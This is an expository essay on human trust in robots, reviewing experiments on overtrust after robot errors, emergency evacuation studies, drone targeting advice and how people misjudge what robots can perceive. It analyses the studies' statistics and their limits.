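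The simple count does much worse over a longer series. In *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021), 110 people imagined spending 28 days on safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day they could choose an enjoyable trip into the jungle or a dull drive to a village, where they could check whether the cat had eaten and call for help if necessary. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth, and anyone who did not check in time lost the cat.

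Participants learned the feeding results only on days when they checked, so the average number of checks is a rough measure of their evidence. The last column of the table applies the running count to that evidence, starting from Dan's prior of two successes and two failures. The fourth-week figure is based on the assumption that participants saw all three failures and no successes.

| Time of rating | Average trust (0–10) | Checks that week | Running count (×10) |
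|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | – | 5.0 |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Week 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 6.7 |

The count follows the rise in trust fairly well, though trust grew a little more slowly than it predicts in the second and third weeks. It does not reproduce the collapse. Doubling the failures lowers the final figure only to 5.6, and each failure would have to count about six times as much as a success to produce 3.4. A trust questionnaire score is not exactly a probability, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

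Participants had at least two good reasons to lower their trust so sharply. First, the failures could kill the cat, and the running count doesn't reflect how serious a failure is. Second, three failures in a row after weeks of success look like a breakdown. The running count treats the robot's success rate as constant, so the early successes still weigh in the robot's favor, but someone who thinks it has broken should largely ignore them.

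Ullrich and colleagues also varied what participants learned before the trip. Participants who watched a video of the robot preparing food successfully began with a trust score of 6.5, compared with 3.5 for those who watched it fail. After one week the scores were 7.6 and 6.8. The effect of first impressions faded with experience, as the running count predicts, but faster than it predicts. People who had read enthusiastic customer reviews began with slightly more trust than those who had read complaints (5.3 against 4.7) but ended with less (2.98 against 3.87). The running count cannot produce this reversal if both groups saw the same results. Disappointment could explain it, since people in Paepcke and Takayama's study were also more disappointed with robot pets when descriptions had raised their expectations.

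The order of a robot's successes and failures also affects trust. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Xu and Howard in which robots that performed well at the start tended to keep people's trust, while early errors led to a lasting decline. The running count does not capture this effect, because it gives the same result whether five failures come before five successes or after them.

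Behaviour in the cat study changed less than the ratings did. The cat could survive for two and a half days without food, so a check every other day, or 3.5 a week, would always have saved it. Participants averaged 3.2 checks in the first week and 2.3 in the third, and 58% of them lost the cat. Rising trust led them to collect less evidence about the robot just before they needed it. Ben's undertrust likewise kept him from learning about his delivery robot. The cat owners' growing trust was reasonable, given what they had seen, but they still needed to check regularly because a failure could kill the cat.

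### Noticing that a robot has changed

Robots can become less reliable when a part wears out, and more reliable after a software update. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which people watched a simulated robot succeed or fail at a series of tasks and judged whether its reliability had changed. They judged before seeing enough results to justify much confidence.

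Ten tasks are too few for a user to detect a moderate drop in a robot's performance reliably while avoiding false alarms. If a robot's success rate drops from 90% to 70%, a user who watches ten tasks and concludes that something is wrong after three or more failures will miss the drop 38% of the time. The same rule gives a false alarm 7% of the time when the robot has not changed. If the user reacts to two failures instead, misses fall to 15% but false alarms rise to 26%. Quick judgements may still be sensible when a false alarm leads only to a brief inspection and a missed fault could injure someone.

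Long experience with a robot can make a user slow to notice a new fault. A user who has seen 90 successes in 100 tasks, and then five failures in the next ten, will still estimate the robot's success rate at 95/110, or 86%, if every result counts equally. Giving recent results more weight helps the user notice the fault sooner but also makes them overreact more often to ordinary bad luck, and no fixed rule avoids both errors.

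Real users seem to respond to changes in a robot's performance, at least when it gets worse. Manor and colleagues describe a navigation study by Desai and others in which trust fell more sharply when a reliable robot deteriorated than when a robot performed badly throughout. This fits the cat owners' reaction. But trust ratings do not always respond to changes in performance, as the earlier experiment with an automated aid showed.

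### From one task to another

People who keep a running count must also decide which results to include. A single count would mislead them if their robot, like the delivery robot, works much better indoors than outdoors. But if they kept a separate count for every task, they would have no evidence whenever the robot tried something new.

*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) tested whether people use what they have seen a robot do in one setting to judge it in another. In virtual reality, 26 participants worked on a spaceship with a wheeled robot that repaired damaged tubes when told to. Then, in a warehouse with the same robot, they rated its ability to do ten jobs and their trust in it for each, and chose which jobs to assign to it. Another 25 people went straight to the warehouse. The researchers expected those who had seen the robot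 work well to rate it higher, particularly for jobs similar to its work on the ship.

Overall trust was almost the same in the two groups, with a median on a five-point scale of 3.40 among those who had worked with the robot and 3.30 among those who had not. Law and colleagues wondered whether people assume that robots work, in which case they would learn nothing new from a good performance, so they had 29 more people work with a faulty robot in the spaceship. During the training session it misheard an order, failed to recognise a damaged tube, reported that its welding tool was stuck and announced a repair it had already finished. This group's median trust in the warehouse was 3.35.

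Trust differed clearly for only one job, fixing broken equipment. Median trust was 2 among people who had never seen the robot before, 3.5 among those who had worked with the functioning robot and 3 among those who had worked with the faulty one. Law and colleagues suggest that participants had seen the robot's welding tool in the spaceship, whereas in the warehouse it was hidden inside the robot's body. If so, the difference reflects what participants had learned about the robot's abilities rather than how well it performed.

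The study's design helps explain this result. A robot's skill at repairing tubes is weak evidence of whether it can welcome delivery drivers, so people had good reason not to change their ratings for every job. The faulty robot's problems were also minor. It made errors only in the training session, recovered from each of them, and then worked properly during the three-minute mission. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

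In a third study, 52 people watched videos of the robot doing one warehouse job and then rated how much they would trust it with another. Across the group, trust did not depend on how similar the two jobs seemed. Individually, trust rose with similarity for 12 people, fell for 23 and showed no relation for 17. Law and colleagues concluded that the transfer of trust between jobs depends solely on the individual's background and judgement. But each person rated only four pairs of jobs, so chance alone would produce many rising and falling trends, and the data do not show that individuals reason so differently. Law and colleagues also cite experiments by Soh and others in which people trusted a robot to a similar degree on similar tasks, and in which a success increased their trust for easier ones.

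Xie and colleagues found more selective transfer. Their 400 online participants played a game in which a drone searched for targets, made maps and fought fires. In each round, they could let the drone choose its own location or spend points to control it themselves. They saw the results of five searches but no results for mapping or firefighting, so they had to judge the drone's ability to do those tasks from its searches. The drone was either capable or incapable, and either cautious or risk-taking. In rain, for example, the capable version succeeded on 83% of searches and the incapable version on none.

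The main analyses cover the 200 participants, half of the total, who thought they were working with a robot. They formed separate views of the drone's ability and its intention (its appetite for risk). Mapping required the same flying skills as searching, and estimates of the drone's ability changed by an average of 14 points out of 100 between those tasks, compared with 17 between searching and firefighting. Firefighting involved the same choice between safe and risky locations as searching, and estimates of the drone's appetite for risk changed by 16 points between those tasks, compared with 22 between searching and mapping. People therefore carried over the belief that was relevant to the new task, but the differences are small. They also largely applied what they knew about the drone's searching to its firefighting, for which they had no evidence.

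Both beliefs affected whether participants let the drone decide. When participants thought the drone tended to take risks, those who preferred the risky location delegated more often and those who preferred safety delegated less often. An overall trust rating predicted these decisions less well than the separate beliefs did. People may thus stop using a robot that pursues an aim they don't share, even if they think it is highly capable.

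The drone's intentions also made its ability harder to judge. A cautious drone picks easy locations, so even a poor one often succeeds. Only 52.5% of the participants who had worked with the incapable, cautious version identified it correctly at the end, and 22.5% thought it was highly capable and cautious. More than half of those who believed another person was flying the drone made that mistake. A robot's success rate on the tasks it has attempted can be very different from its performance on the tasks a user has in mind.

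### After an error

Designers often want a robot to win back trust after a mistake. If people have reacted too strongly to a rare error, restoring trust brings it closer to the robot's actual reliability. But if the robot really is unreliable, people are right to trust it less.

After a failed delivery, Naderi and colleagues had their robot show a sad face, apologise aloud and ask for a second chance. Average trust rose from 57.0 to 65.6, recovering 44% of the trust lost after the failure. In another task, where the robot counted the remaining bricks, the apology recovered 38% of the loss. A running count of the robot's successes and failures cannot explain either rise, because the robot had not succeeded at anything between the failure and the rise in trust.

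In the delivery task, ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s after the apology, but ratings of its reliability and competence reached only the low 60s. Participants apparently liked the robot again without fully believing in its ability. All 30 received the apology, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of a short wait or of answering the same questions again.

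An explanation can do more for trust than an apology because it may contain evidence. Kox and colleagues sent 82 participants on a virtual military mission with a robot that left the planned route. The robot regularly explained to half of them what it was doing and why. Trust fell among participants who heard no explanation but stayed stable among those who did, and the explanations did not increase perceived workload. The outcome also affected trust, to the same extent in both groups.

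The robot's new route in this experiment sometimes led to a better result than the plan, so changing route was not necessarily an error. An explanation could help participants see that a surprising decision was sensible, in which case stable trust may be well founded. But explanations would do harm if a robot could give a convincing reason for every bad decision.

Social behaviour is a more doubtful remedy, because it usually conveys nothing about how well the robot works. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes a study published in *Science Robotics* in which 50 people talked and made joint decisions with the robot Pepper. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted them or insisted on illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others.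 Its errors reduced participants' trust and its influence on their decisions, whether or not it was expressive.

Expressiveness did change participants' physical response. Their oxytocin levels rose when the animated robot misbehaved. Oxytocin is popularly associated with affection, but participants with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that the higher levels reflected suspicion. This is a correlation, so it does not show that oxytocin caused the distrust.

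Manor and colleagues obtained a very different result with a robotic dog. Eighty students each took turns with the dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed to. It was also either attentive or inattentive during the student's turns. The attentive dog followed the student, danced when they found a useful cube and hung its head when they did not, while the inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react. A hidden operator controlled the dog throughout.

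The students then solved nine visual puzzles, and the dog indicated its own choice before they gave each answer. It was right on the three easiest and wrong on five of the harder ones. Manor and colleagues counted how often students chose the same wrong answer as the dog. Students who had worked with the poor but attentive searcher did so more often than those who had worked with the poor and inattentive one, and about as often as those whose dog had searched well. Their ratings of its reliability and ability followed the same pattern. In interviews, 68% of them expressed high trust in the dog's judgement, and one said the dog was "like me" because neither was always right.

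The ratings provide stronger evidence than the puzzles, where the key comparison was only just statistically significant. Each group had about 20 students, so finding no difference between the attentive dog that failed and the successful dogs does not prove that students trusted them equally. The experimenters had also told everyone that the dog was still in training, which may have made its errors easier to forgive.

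The kind of error may explain why attentiveness preserved trust in the dog but expressiveness did not preserve trust in Pepper. The dog searched badly but treated its partner well, whereas Pepper's faults were partly social, and a robot that makes eye contact while interrupting may seem more annoying than one that sits still. Cantucci and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the dog's, since a friendly manner did not increase people's confidence in their robot's ability or willingness to delegate to it. However, their participants watched short clips on a screen, while the students spent a whole search with the dog following them around.

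Manor and colleagues cite Christoforakos and colleagues' second experiment because it seems to support the value of warmth. Viewers trusted Pepper more when it consoled a losing player and helped them win than when it mocked the player and gloated. But the unpleasant Pepper also deliberately gave the player a wrong answer, so viewers had good reason to distrust its advice regardless of its manner.

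Manor and colleagues consider the effect of attentiveness useful and suggest that a warehouse robot arm could lean towards workers, look at them and make cheerful gestures so that they continue to trust it despite occasional errors. That could help if workers would otherwise abandon a good machine after one mistake. But in their experiment, the attentive dog had found only one useful cube, and students' continued trust in it led them to copy more of its wrong answers. A worker who similarly trusts a robot arm may stop checking where it puts its load.

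## Why do people follow robots that have just made mistakes?

The students who copied a robotic dog's wrong answers risked little by doing so. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech expected people to be much warier of an unreliable robot if their safety seemed to depend on it. They tested this by staging a fire, and published the results in 2016 as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*.

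### The Georgia Tech fire experiment

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who did not know it was about emergencies. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took some participants straight to the room but led others into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before getting there.

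While the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit up in red and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Participants had not known about this exit, and it had no exit sign, unlike the door they had come in by. Following the robot also went against people's tendency to leave a building in an emergency by the door they entered.

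The main experiment had 26 participants. Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that 13 had an efficient guide and 13 had one that lost its way. All 26 followed the robot. Groups of 13 are small, but the result makes widespread refusal unlikely. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, all 13 people in that group would follow it only about one time in 18.

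The researchers then tested 16 more people, in three small groups, with robots that performed worse. For some, the robot stopped moving before the emergency and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For others, it made an obvious error during the emergency, pointing towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In a 2016 radio interview, WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?*, Robinette said that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two stayed beside it, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter there what was going on. All of the first 26 had followed, so 11 of the other 16 must have too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as writing that only errors during the emergency had persuaded anyone not to follow.

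Afterwards, participants said they had trusted the robot. Few had noticed the exit sign, and Wagner notes that their attention was on the robot. They also rated the emergency low on realism, so it is unclear how much danger they thought they were in.

Following the robot to the back exit was not obviously foolish. Smoke filled the hallway people had entered through, which gave them a reason to try another way out, and getting lost on the way to a meeting room is weak evidence that a robot doesn't know where the exits are. Heading for a dark, blocked room, as some people did, is harder to justify.

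### Failures in a simulated maze

The result surprised the researchers partly because people had reacted differently in their simulations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two online experiments in which people had to find the exit from a maze of virtual offices. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. A good guide reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one either wandered for 90 seconds before finding it or stopped in a corner far from it.

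In one experiment, participants lost some or all of a $1 bonus if they took longer than 30 seconds. In the other, the screen announced an emergency, and participants "survived" only if they got out within a minute. The table shows what people who used the robot in the first round did and said in the second.

| Second round | After good guidance | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus version: used the robot again | 83% | 70% |
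| Bonus version: said they trusted it | 80% | 40% |
| Emergency version: used the robot again | 97% | 52% |
| Emergency version: said they trusted it | 90% | 37% |

In the online emergency version, one failure led about half of the participants to reject the robot's help, but in the building nobody rejected it after seeing it get lost. The two failures were quite different. The online robot had failed to find an exit in time, which was the same task participants needed it to do next, and the failure had usually "killed" them. The robot in the building had only been slow to find a meeting room.

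The timing of the decision also differed. Online participants chose calmly before the round began, while those in the building chose as an alarm sounded and a robot pointed the way. Wagner's slides describe further simulations in which a robot that had taken a roundabout route apologised, promised to do better or gave a reason to follow it. In one comparison, trust was 23% when the message came early and 70% when it came just before participants chose an exit. A robot's behaviour while people are deciding can apparently influence them more than its past performance.

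Some people did not realise that the robot had failed. In pilot tests, a few participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others watched a robot bump repeatedly into a wall without realising it was stuck. Even in the main experiments, where the researchers had chosen failures that were easier to spot, eight people who used a bad robot again had not noticed its poor performance.

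Using the robot again could also be sensible. Participants in the emergency version had read that about half of people survived without a robot, so the robot was worth using if they still expected it to succeed more than half the time. On the running count described earlier, one failure lowers Carla's estimate from 80% to 73% and Dan's from 50% to 40%. Both have taken the failure into account, but Carla should use the robot again and Dan should go alone.

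### Following a robot towards danger

In a virtual-reality study led from the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five people followed a robot into obvious mortal danger after it had lost its way and admitted its mistakes, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. The study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, and a Korean reporter, 홍 (2026), describes it more fully in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*.

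About 300 students entered a detailed virtual copy of the researchers' laboratory. The guide robot went the wrong way twice and admitted it, then announced an emergency and told participants to follow. Some experienced a fire, with hot air from a heater and the smell of smoke from a device around their necks. Others experienced a shooting, with recorded screams and breaking glass. Of the participants told to follow this robot, 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.

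The robot's appearance made a large difference. Sixty-nine percent of participants followed a humanoid robot, compared with 49% who followed a plainer one. If the two groups were the same size, as the overall figure of 59% suggests, this 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points.

When the robot shut down, every participant went to a safe place or hid, so they evidently understood the danger and could find safety without help. This makes following the robot harder to excuse than in the Georgia Tech study, where participants had no way of knowing whether the back exit was worse than the front. The visible danger may also be why 41% of the students refused to follow, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

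People can also defer to a robot by staying where they are. UC Merced describes another study by the same laboratory in which over half of the participants delayed evacuating because a robot told them to stay.

### How realistic are staged emergencies?

It would be unethical to lead students towards a real fire, so studies like this depend on people taking virtual danger seriously. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), an early account of the virtual laboratory, reports that participants took a simulated shooting seriously and behaved much as people had in physical experiments.

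*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a more direct test. The researchers registered their plan in advance, then recreated an earlier physical experiment in virtual reality. In both versions, participants followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although familiar ones were nearby. Participants' choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were similar in the two versions.

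This is good evidence that people don't follow robots merely because the building is virtual. But the physical emergency was also staged, with an alarm but no visible flames or gunfire. The comparison supports simulating emergencies in a headset instead of with a smoke machine, but it can't show how people would behave in a real fire. Other comparisons of virtual and physical emergencies have had mixed results. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* cites a study of hotel evacuations in which people chose similar exits in some scenarios and different ones in others, though that study didn't use an immersive headset.

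The very high rates of following may not carry over to crowds either. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites another team's simulated evacuation in which a physical robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees. People in a crowd can follow one another instead of the robot, which someone alone in a smoky hallway can't do.

### Random advice about whether to fire

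Evacuees have to decide quickly, but participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) could take as long as they liked. Each participant controlled a simulated armed drone and saw eight images of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

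A robot then agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Participants did this 12 times and never learned whether they were right. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. The researchers had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously, as UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes.

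| Result | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with online participants, their final answers were correct less than half the time. In both experiments, participants reversed their decisions about firing in more than 60% of the cases where the robot disagreed. They changed their answers less often when they had first identified the target as civilian, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

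Holbrook and colleagues point out that people might have been expected to ignore a robot that disagreed with them half the time. Whether they could have worked out that its advice was worthless depends on what they thought of their own ability. If a participant is right with probability *p*, the robot is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then

chance that they agree = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

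If a participant is right 72% of the time and the robot agrees with them half the time in the long run, the robot must be guessing (*q* = 0.5). But a participant who thinks they are guessing (*p* = 0.5) should expect the robot to agree half the time however accurate it is. Participants' confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 out of 100, so many may have thought they were close to guessing.

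Twelve trials were too few to show whether the robot's advice was random, even for someone who knew their own accuracy. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have about a 16% chance of disagreeing with a 72% accurate participant on at least six of the 12 trials. It is therefore understandable that participants did not discover that the advice was random, but they usually accepted it without any evidence that it was good.

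### Competing explanations

After the fire experiment, Wagner suggested that people believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". The drone experiments support this explanation most directly. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often when it disagreed with them. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of five and their own 2.9. They gave these ratings after the task, though, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having listened to it.

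Holbrook and colleagues take the link with intelligence as a sign that participants were not simply deferring to authority. People often obey an authority, such as a fire marshal, because they assume it knows more than they do, so the two explanations are hard to separate. But people can also obey an authority without assuming this. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, found that about half of their participants kept doing a tedious task on a robot's instructions after saying they wanted to stop, although they didn't need the robot's expertise to know that they were bored. The robot's body and apparent autonomy had no detectable effect on obedience, and the researchers suspect that its perceived authority mattered more.

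The UC Merced researchers emphasise stress, which they say narrows people's attention and judgement and strengthens their urge to rely on others. This fits the Georgia Tech participants who watched the robot and missed the exit sign. But the UC Merced students found safety despite their stress once the robot was off, and people also deferred to robots in the drone and tedious tasks, where they had no need to escape. Uncertainty may matter more than stress. In the laboratory drone experiment, participants who changed their answers after a disagreement had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers.

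People are probably more likely to follow a robot they like, but liking it isn't necessary. 홍 reports that students who felt more warmly towards robots were more likely to follow one into danger, but about half followed even the plainer robot. In the online drone experiment, participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that looked nothing like a person, and 65.1% with a similar machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a human appearance matters more when it seems relevant to the task, and people may not think a face helps a robot to classify pictures. A human appearance can also reduce trust. Ayaz and colleagues found that an expressive humanoid aroused suspicion when it made errors in calm conversation.

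Obedience to the experimenter is the most troublesome explanation because it would make the results an artefact of the laboratory. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that participants may have known they were safe, followed the robot out of politeness or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Participants had already followed it at the start of the session. The three who went to the front door also asked the experimenter what was happening. In the UC Merced study, everyone fled to safety after the robot shut down, but this doesn't rule out obedience because there was no longer an instruction to obey.

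This objection applies less to the drone experiments because the robot told participants that the decisions were theirs. In the study mentioned earlier, in which a robot asked to enter a university dormitory, people did not know they were in an experiment. Wagner reports that 80% of them opened the door when the robot had an excuse, although the university had recently warned students about security. But that robot had not just made a mistake.

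Belief in the robot's competence is therefore the best-supported explanation for the drone decisions. The evacuation experiments can't separate that belief from obedience to the experimenter. A new experiment could do so by telling participants, before the alarm, that their part in the study was over and they could leave by any door.

### Does following a robot show trust?

Wagner illustrates the role of risk in trust with a person who can lean back and hope that a partner catches them. Staying upright gives the person a payoff of 6 whatever the partner does, while leaning back gives 12 if the partner catches them and nothing otherwise. Only a person who leans back risks anything on the partner. By the same reasoning, a student who thinks the smoke is fake risks nothing by choosing either exit, so following the robot reveals little about trust. This makes the low realism ratings in the fire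 experiment a serious problem. Participants said they trusted the robot, which is some evidence of trust, but they said so after following it.

The maze experiments show the difference between following and trust more clearly. In the bonus version, 20 of the 42 people who used a robot again after it had failed did not say that they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 used it out of curiosity. The correlation between trust and use was 0.75 in the emergency version, compared with 0.42 in the bonus version. Robinette and colleagues conclude that a small bonus is a poor substitute for danger in research on trust. Even in the emergency version, one person who rejected the robot said they trusted it, because they were confident that it would not find the exit.

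People may also comply when they recognise a serious risk. Wagner reports that 15 people in the dormitory study said afterwards that they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. If they were sincere, letting the robot in showed very little about their confidence in it.

People who follow a robot into a fire out of politeness are in as much danger as those who trust it, but the remedy may be different. After the fire experiment, Robinette proposed that a robot should tell people when it has made a mistake and whether to trust it in future. The UC Merced robot admitted its mistakes, but most students still followed it. Such admissions are even less likely to help people who follow a robot for reasons other than trust.

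*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason for designing robots that keep out of evacuees' way instead of leading them. Such robots would not lead anyone the wrong way, but evacuees would also lose the help of a reliable guide. Wagner notes that after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation.

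## What do people assume a robot can see, hear and know?

Wagner explained the result of the fire experiment by saying that people think robots know more about the world than robots actually do. Much of what a robot knows about its surroundings comes from its sensors, and bystanders usually have to guess what those have picked up. The guess matters most when a person and a robot are about to cross paths. *Is implicit level 2 visual perspective taking embodied* (2022) gives the everyday example of people working out whether an oncoming driver has noticed them before they step into a road. Similarly, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) suggest in *Do You See what I See?* that someone who believes a robot knows they are there may expect it to avoid them.

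A pedestrian who misjudges what a robot can see, hear or know may walk in front of one that hasn't detected them, or stand waiting for one that has already stopped to let them pass. These beliefs can also affect whom people blame for a collision, because people expect more of an agent that could see the danger.

A pedestrian who thinks a robot has seen them is assuming that they are within range of a working sensor, that the software has picked them out from the background and recognised them as a person, and that the robot will give way. People can usually assume the equivalent about a driver who looks at them and nods, but a robot may manage the early steps and fail at a later one.

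### How robots sense their surroundings

A robot's software has to find and identify objects in a camera image that covers only part of the scene. People can see across more than 180° without turning their heads. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) gives a field of view of 54.4° for Pepper and 54° for Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. One metre away, Pepper's camera covers a strip about 1.03 metres wide. Pepper can turn its head to see more, but not while it needs to watch what its hands are doing.

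A laser scanner measures distance by timing how long a pulse of light takes to come back. Many scanners sweep a single horizontal plane, so they miss anything above or below that height. They work in the dark but can miss clear glass, because the light may pass straight through it. These scanners measure shapes and distances but don't identify objects, and a pair of shins can look much like two chair legs in the scan data.

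With several microphones, a robot can estimate where a sound came from by comparing when the sound reached each one. Noise from crowds and the robot's own motors makes this harder. Speech-to-text software may produce nothing useful from a scream or the crash of a falling box.

A robot's body may reveal little about what it can see, hear or know. Its cameras can be in its forehead or chest, and its eyes can be lamps or drawings. *Enhancing the Sense of Attention from an Assistance Mobile Robot* concerns a robot with a cartoon face on a flat screen, whose gaze the designers adjusted to make people feel looked at. Software draws the pupils of such a face, and their direction may have nothing to do with where a camera is pointing. Even when a camera is pointing at someone, nothing on the outside shows whether the software has recognised them.

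### Predicting what a robot has noticed

Thellman and Ziemke tested whether people can keep track of what a robot knows. They adapted a task psychologists use to study how children and adults reason about other people's beliefs. In their videos, an experimenter put a ball in one of two baskets in front of the robot Pepper, drew a curtain between Pepper and the baskets, and moved the ball to the other basket. Someone then asked where the ball was, and Pepper answered by pointing. An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at one of Pepper's arms before it moved, which showed where they expected Pepper to point.

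One version used a blackout curtain and another a transparent shower curtain. In a third, the curtain was opaque but the baskets made distinctive noises, so a person behind it could have worked out that the ball had moved. Each version had 30 participants, but only a minority glanced at either arm early enough for the glance to count.

| Version | Could a person tell that the ball had moved? | Expected Pepper to know |
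|---|---|---|
| Opaque curtain, silent baskets | No | 2 of 13 |
| Transparent curtain, silent baskets | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| Opaque curtain, noisy baskets | Yes | 8 of 8 |

Pepper was not seeing or hearing anything in the videos, so these predictions were neither right nor wrong. Thellman and Ziemke calculated how often they would have been wrong for robots with different senses. If a robot could see through the blackout curtain, 85% of the predictions would have been wrong. If it could see through the transparent curtain, as a person can, 40% would have been wrong, and if it could not, 60% would have been wrong. If a robot could not interpret the noises, every prediction would have been wrong.

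They concluded that people tend to assume a robot perceives the world much as they do, and therefore have trouble predicting one that doesn't. The blackout result supports this, but the even split over the transparent curtain looks more like uncertainty. The noise result would be the most striking, because it would mean people assumed Pepper had heard the baskets, recognised the sounds and understood what they meant. However, the paper reports this result inconsistently. In the results section, all eight glances went to the arm that, by the paper's key, would mean Pepper had not heard the move, but the discussion treats them as showing that it had. If the key is right, the result is the opposite of the one given in the discussion.

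The participants in the two silent versions then watched four more rounds, in which Pepper behaved as if it could see through the blackout curtain, or as if it could not see through the transparent one. Only 26% of predictions were correct in the first round, before anyone had seen how Pepper would respond, but 64% were correct in the second and between 69% and 75% after that. One observation produced most of the improvement, which makes sense because a robot with human-like sight would have pointed to the other basket.

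People can evidently revise their assumptions quickly when a robot plainly contradicts them. But they may not have learned much about what Pepper could see, because the ball changed baskets every round and so Pepper's arms alternated. In the later rounds, anyone who noticed this could predict the next move without thinking about Pepper's eyesight.

Thellman and Ziemke also tried telling people about the robot's senses. Another 65 participants watched all three versions. About half of them first read a statement about what the robot could sense, for example that it could see through structures that are opaque to humans. Those who read a statement predicted correctly 63% of the time, compared with 44% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may be of limited value, but with only 74 usable predictions, the true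 benefit could plausibly be anything from nothing to about 40 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant in the blackout version, where the information contradicted people's assumptions most directly.

### Misjudging a robot's field of view

Many robots have a narrow field of view. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a robot was tidying the middle of a table when someone asked it to pass a cup that was at one end, outside its view. Participants assumed that the robot could see the cup and wanted an explanation for its behaviour, which would have made sense to them if they had known how little it saw. In their *mental model*, or working picture of how the robot perceives, decides and acts, it had a human field of view.

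To measure this error, Wang and colleagues had 41 students assemble a toy aeroplane with parts and tools that lay in front of Pepper. When participants needed an item, they asked Pepper to hand it over if they thought Pepper could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. They never learned whether their judgements were right. In some rounds, a headset added virtual objects to show the limits of Pepper's view.

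| What participants saw | Correct judgements | Average confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper as built | 66% | 5.7 |
| Pepper with deeper eye sockets | 85% | 5.6 |
| Blocks beside Pepper's eyes | 71% | 5.3 |
| Panels from Pepper's eyes to the table | 81% | 6.2 |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of its view | 95% | 5.9 |

Wang and colleagues take the 66% accuracy to mean that about one in three participants misunderstood Pepper's field of view. The true proportion could be much higher. On average, two and a half of the four items were in view, so someone who thought Pepper could see the whole table would have been right about 63% of the time, almost as often as the participants were. About half the participants said they had experience with robots, so inexperience alone does not explain the errors.

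Participants also had little idea when they were wrong. Those who misjudged the unmodified Pepper robot's view rated their confidence at 5.6 out of seven on average, compared with 5.7 for the whole group. People this confident have no reason to check whether the robot has seen them.

The panels caused a new misunderstanding. They marked the areas Pepper could not see, but they looked semi-transparent in the headset, and some participants took them for beams showing what it *could* see. All four people who were wrong in this round gave this explanation or a similar one, and their average confidence was 6.5. Only about 20 people saw the panels, and about 20 saw the blocks on the table, so the percentages for these two designs are uncertain.

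### Eyes, minds and opinions

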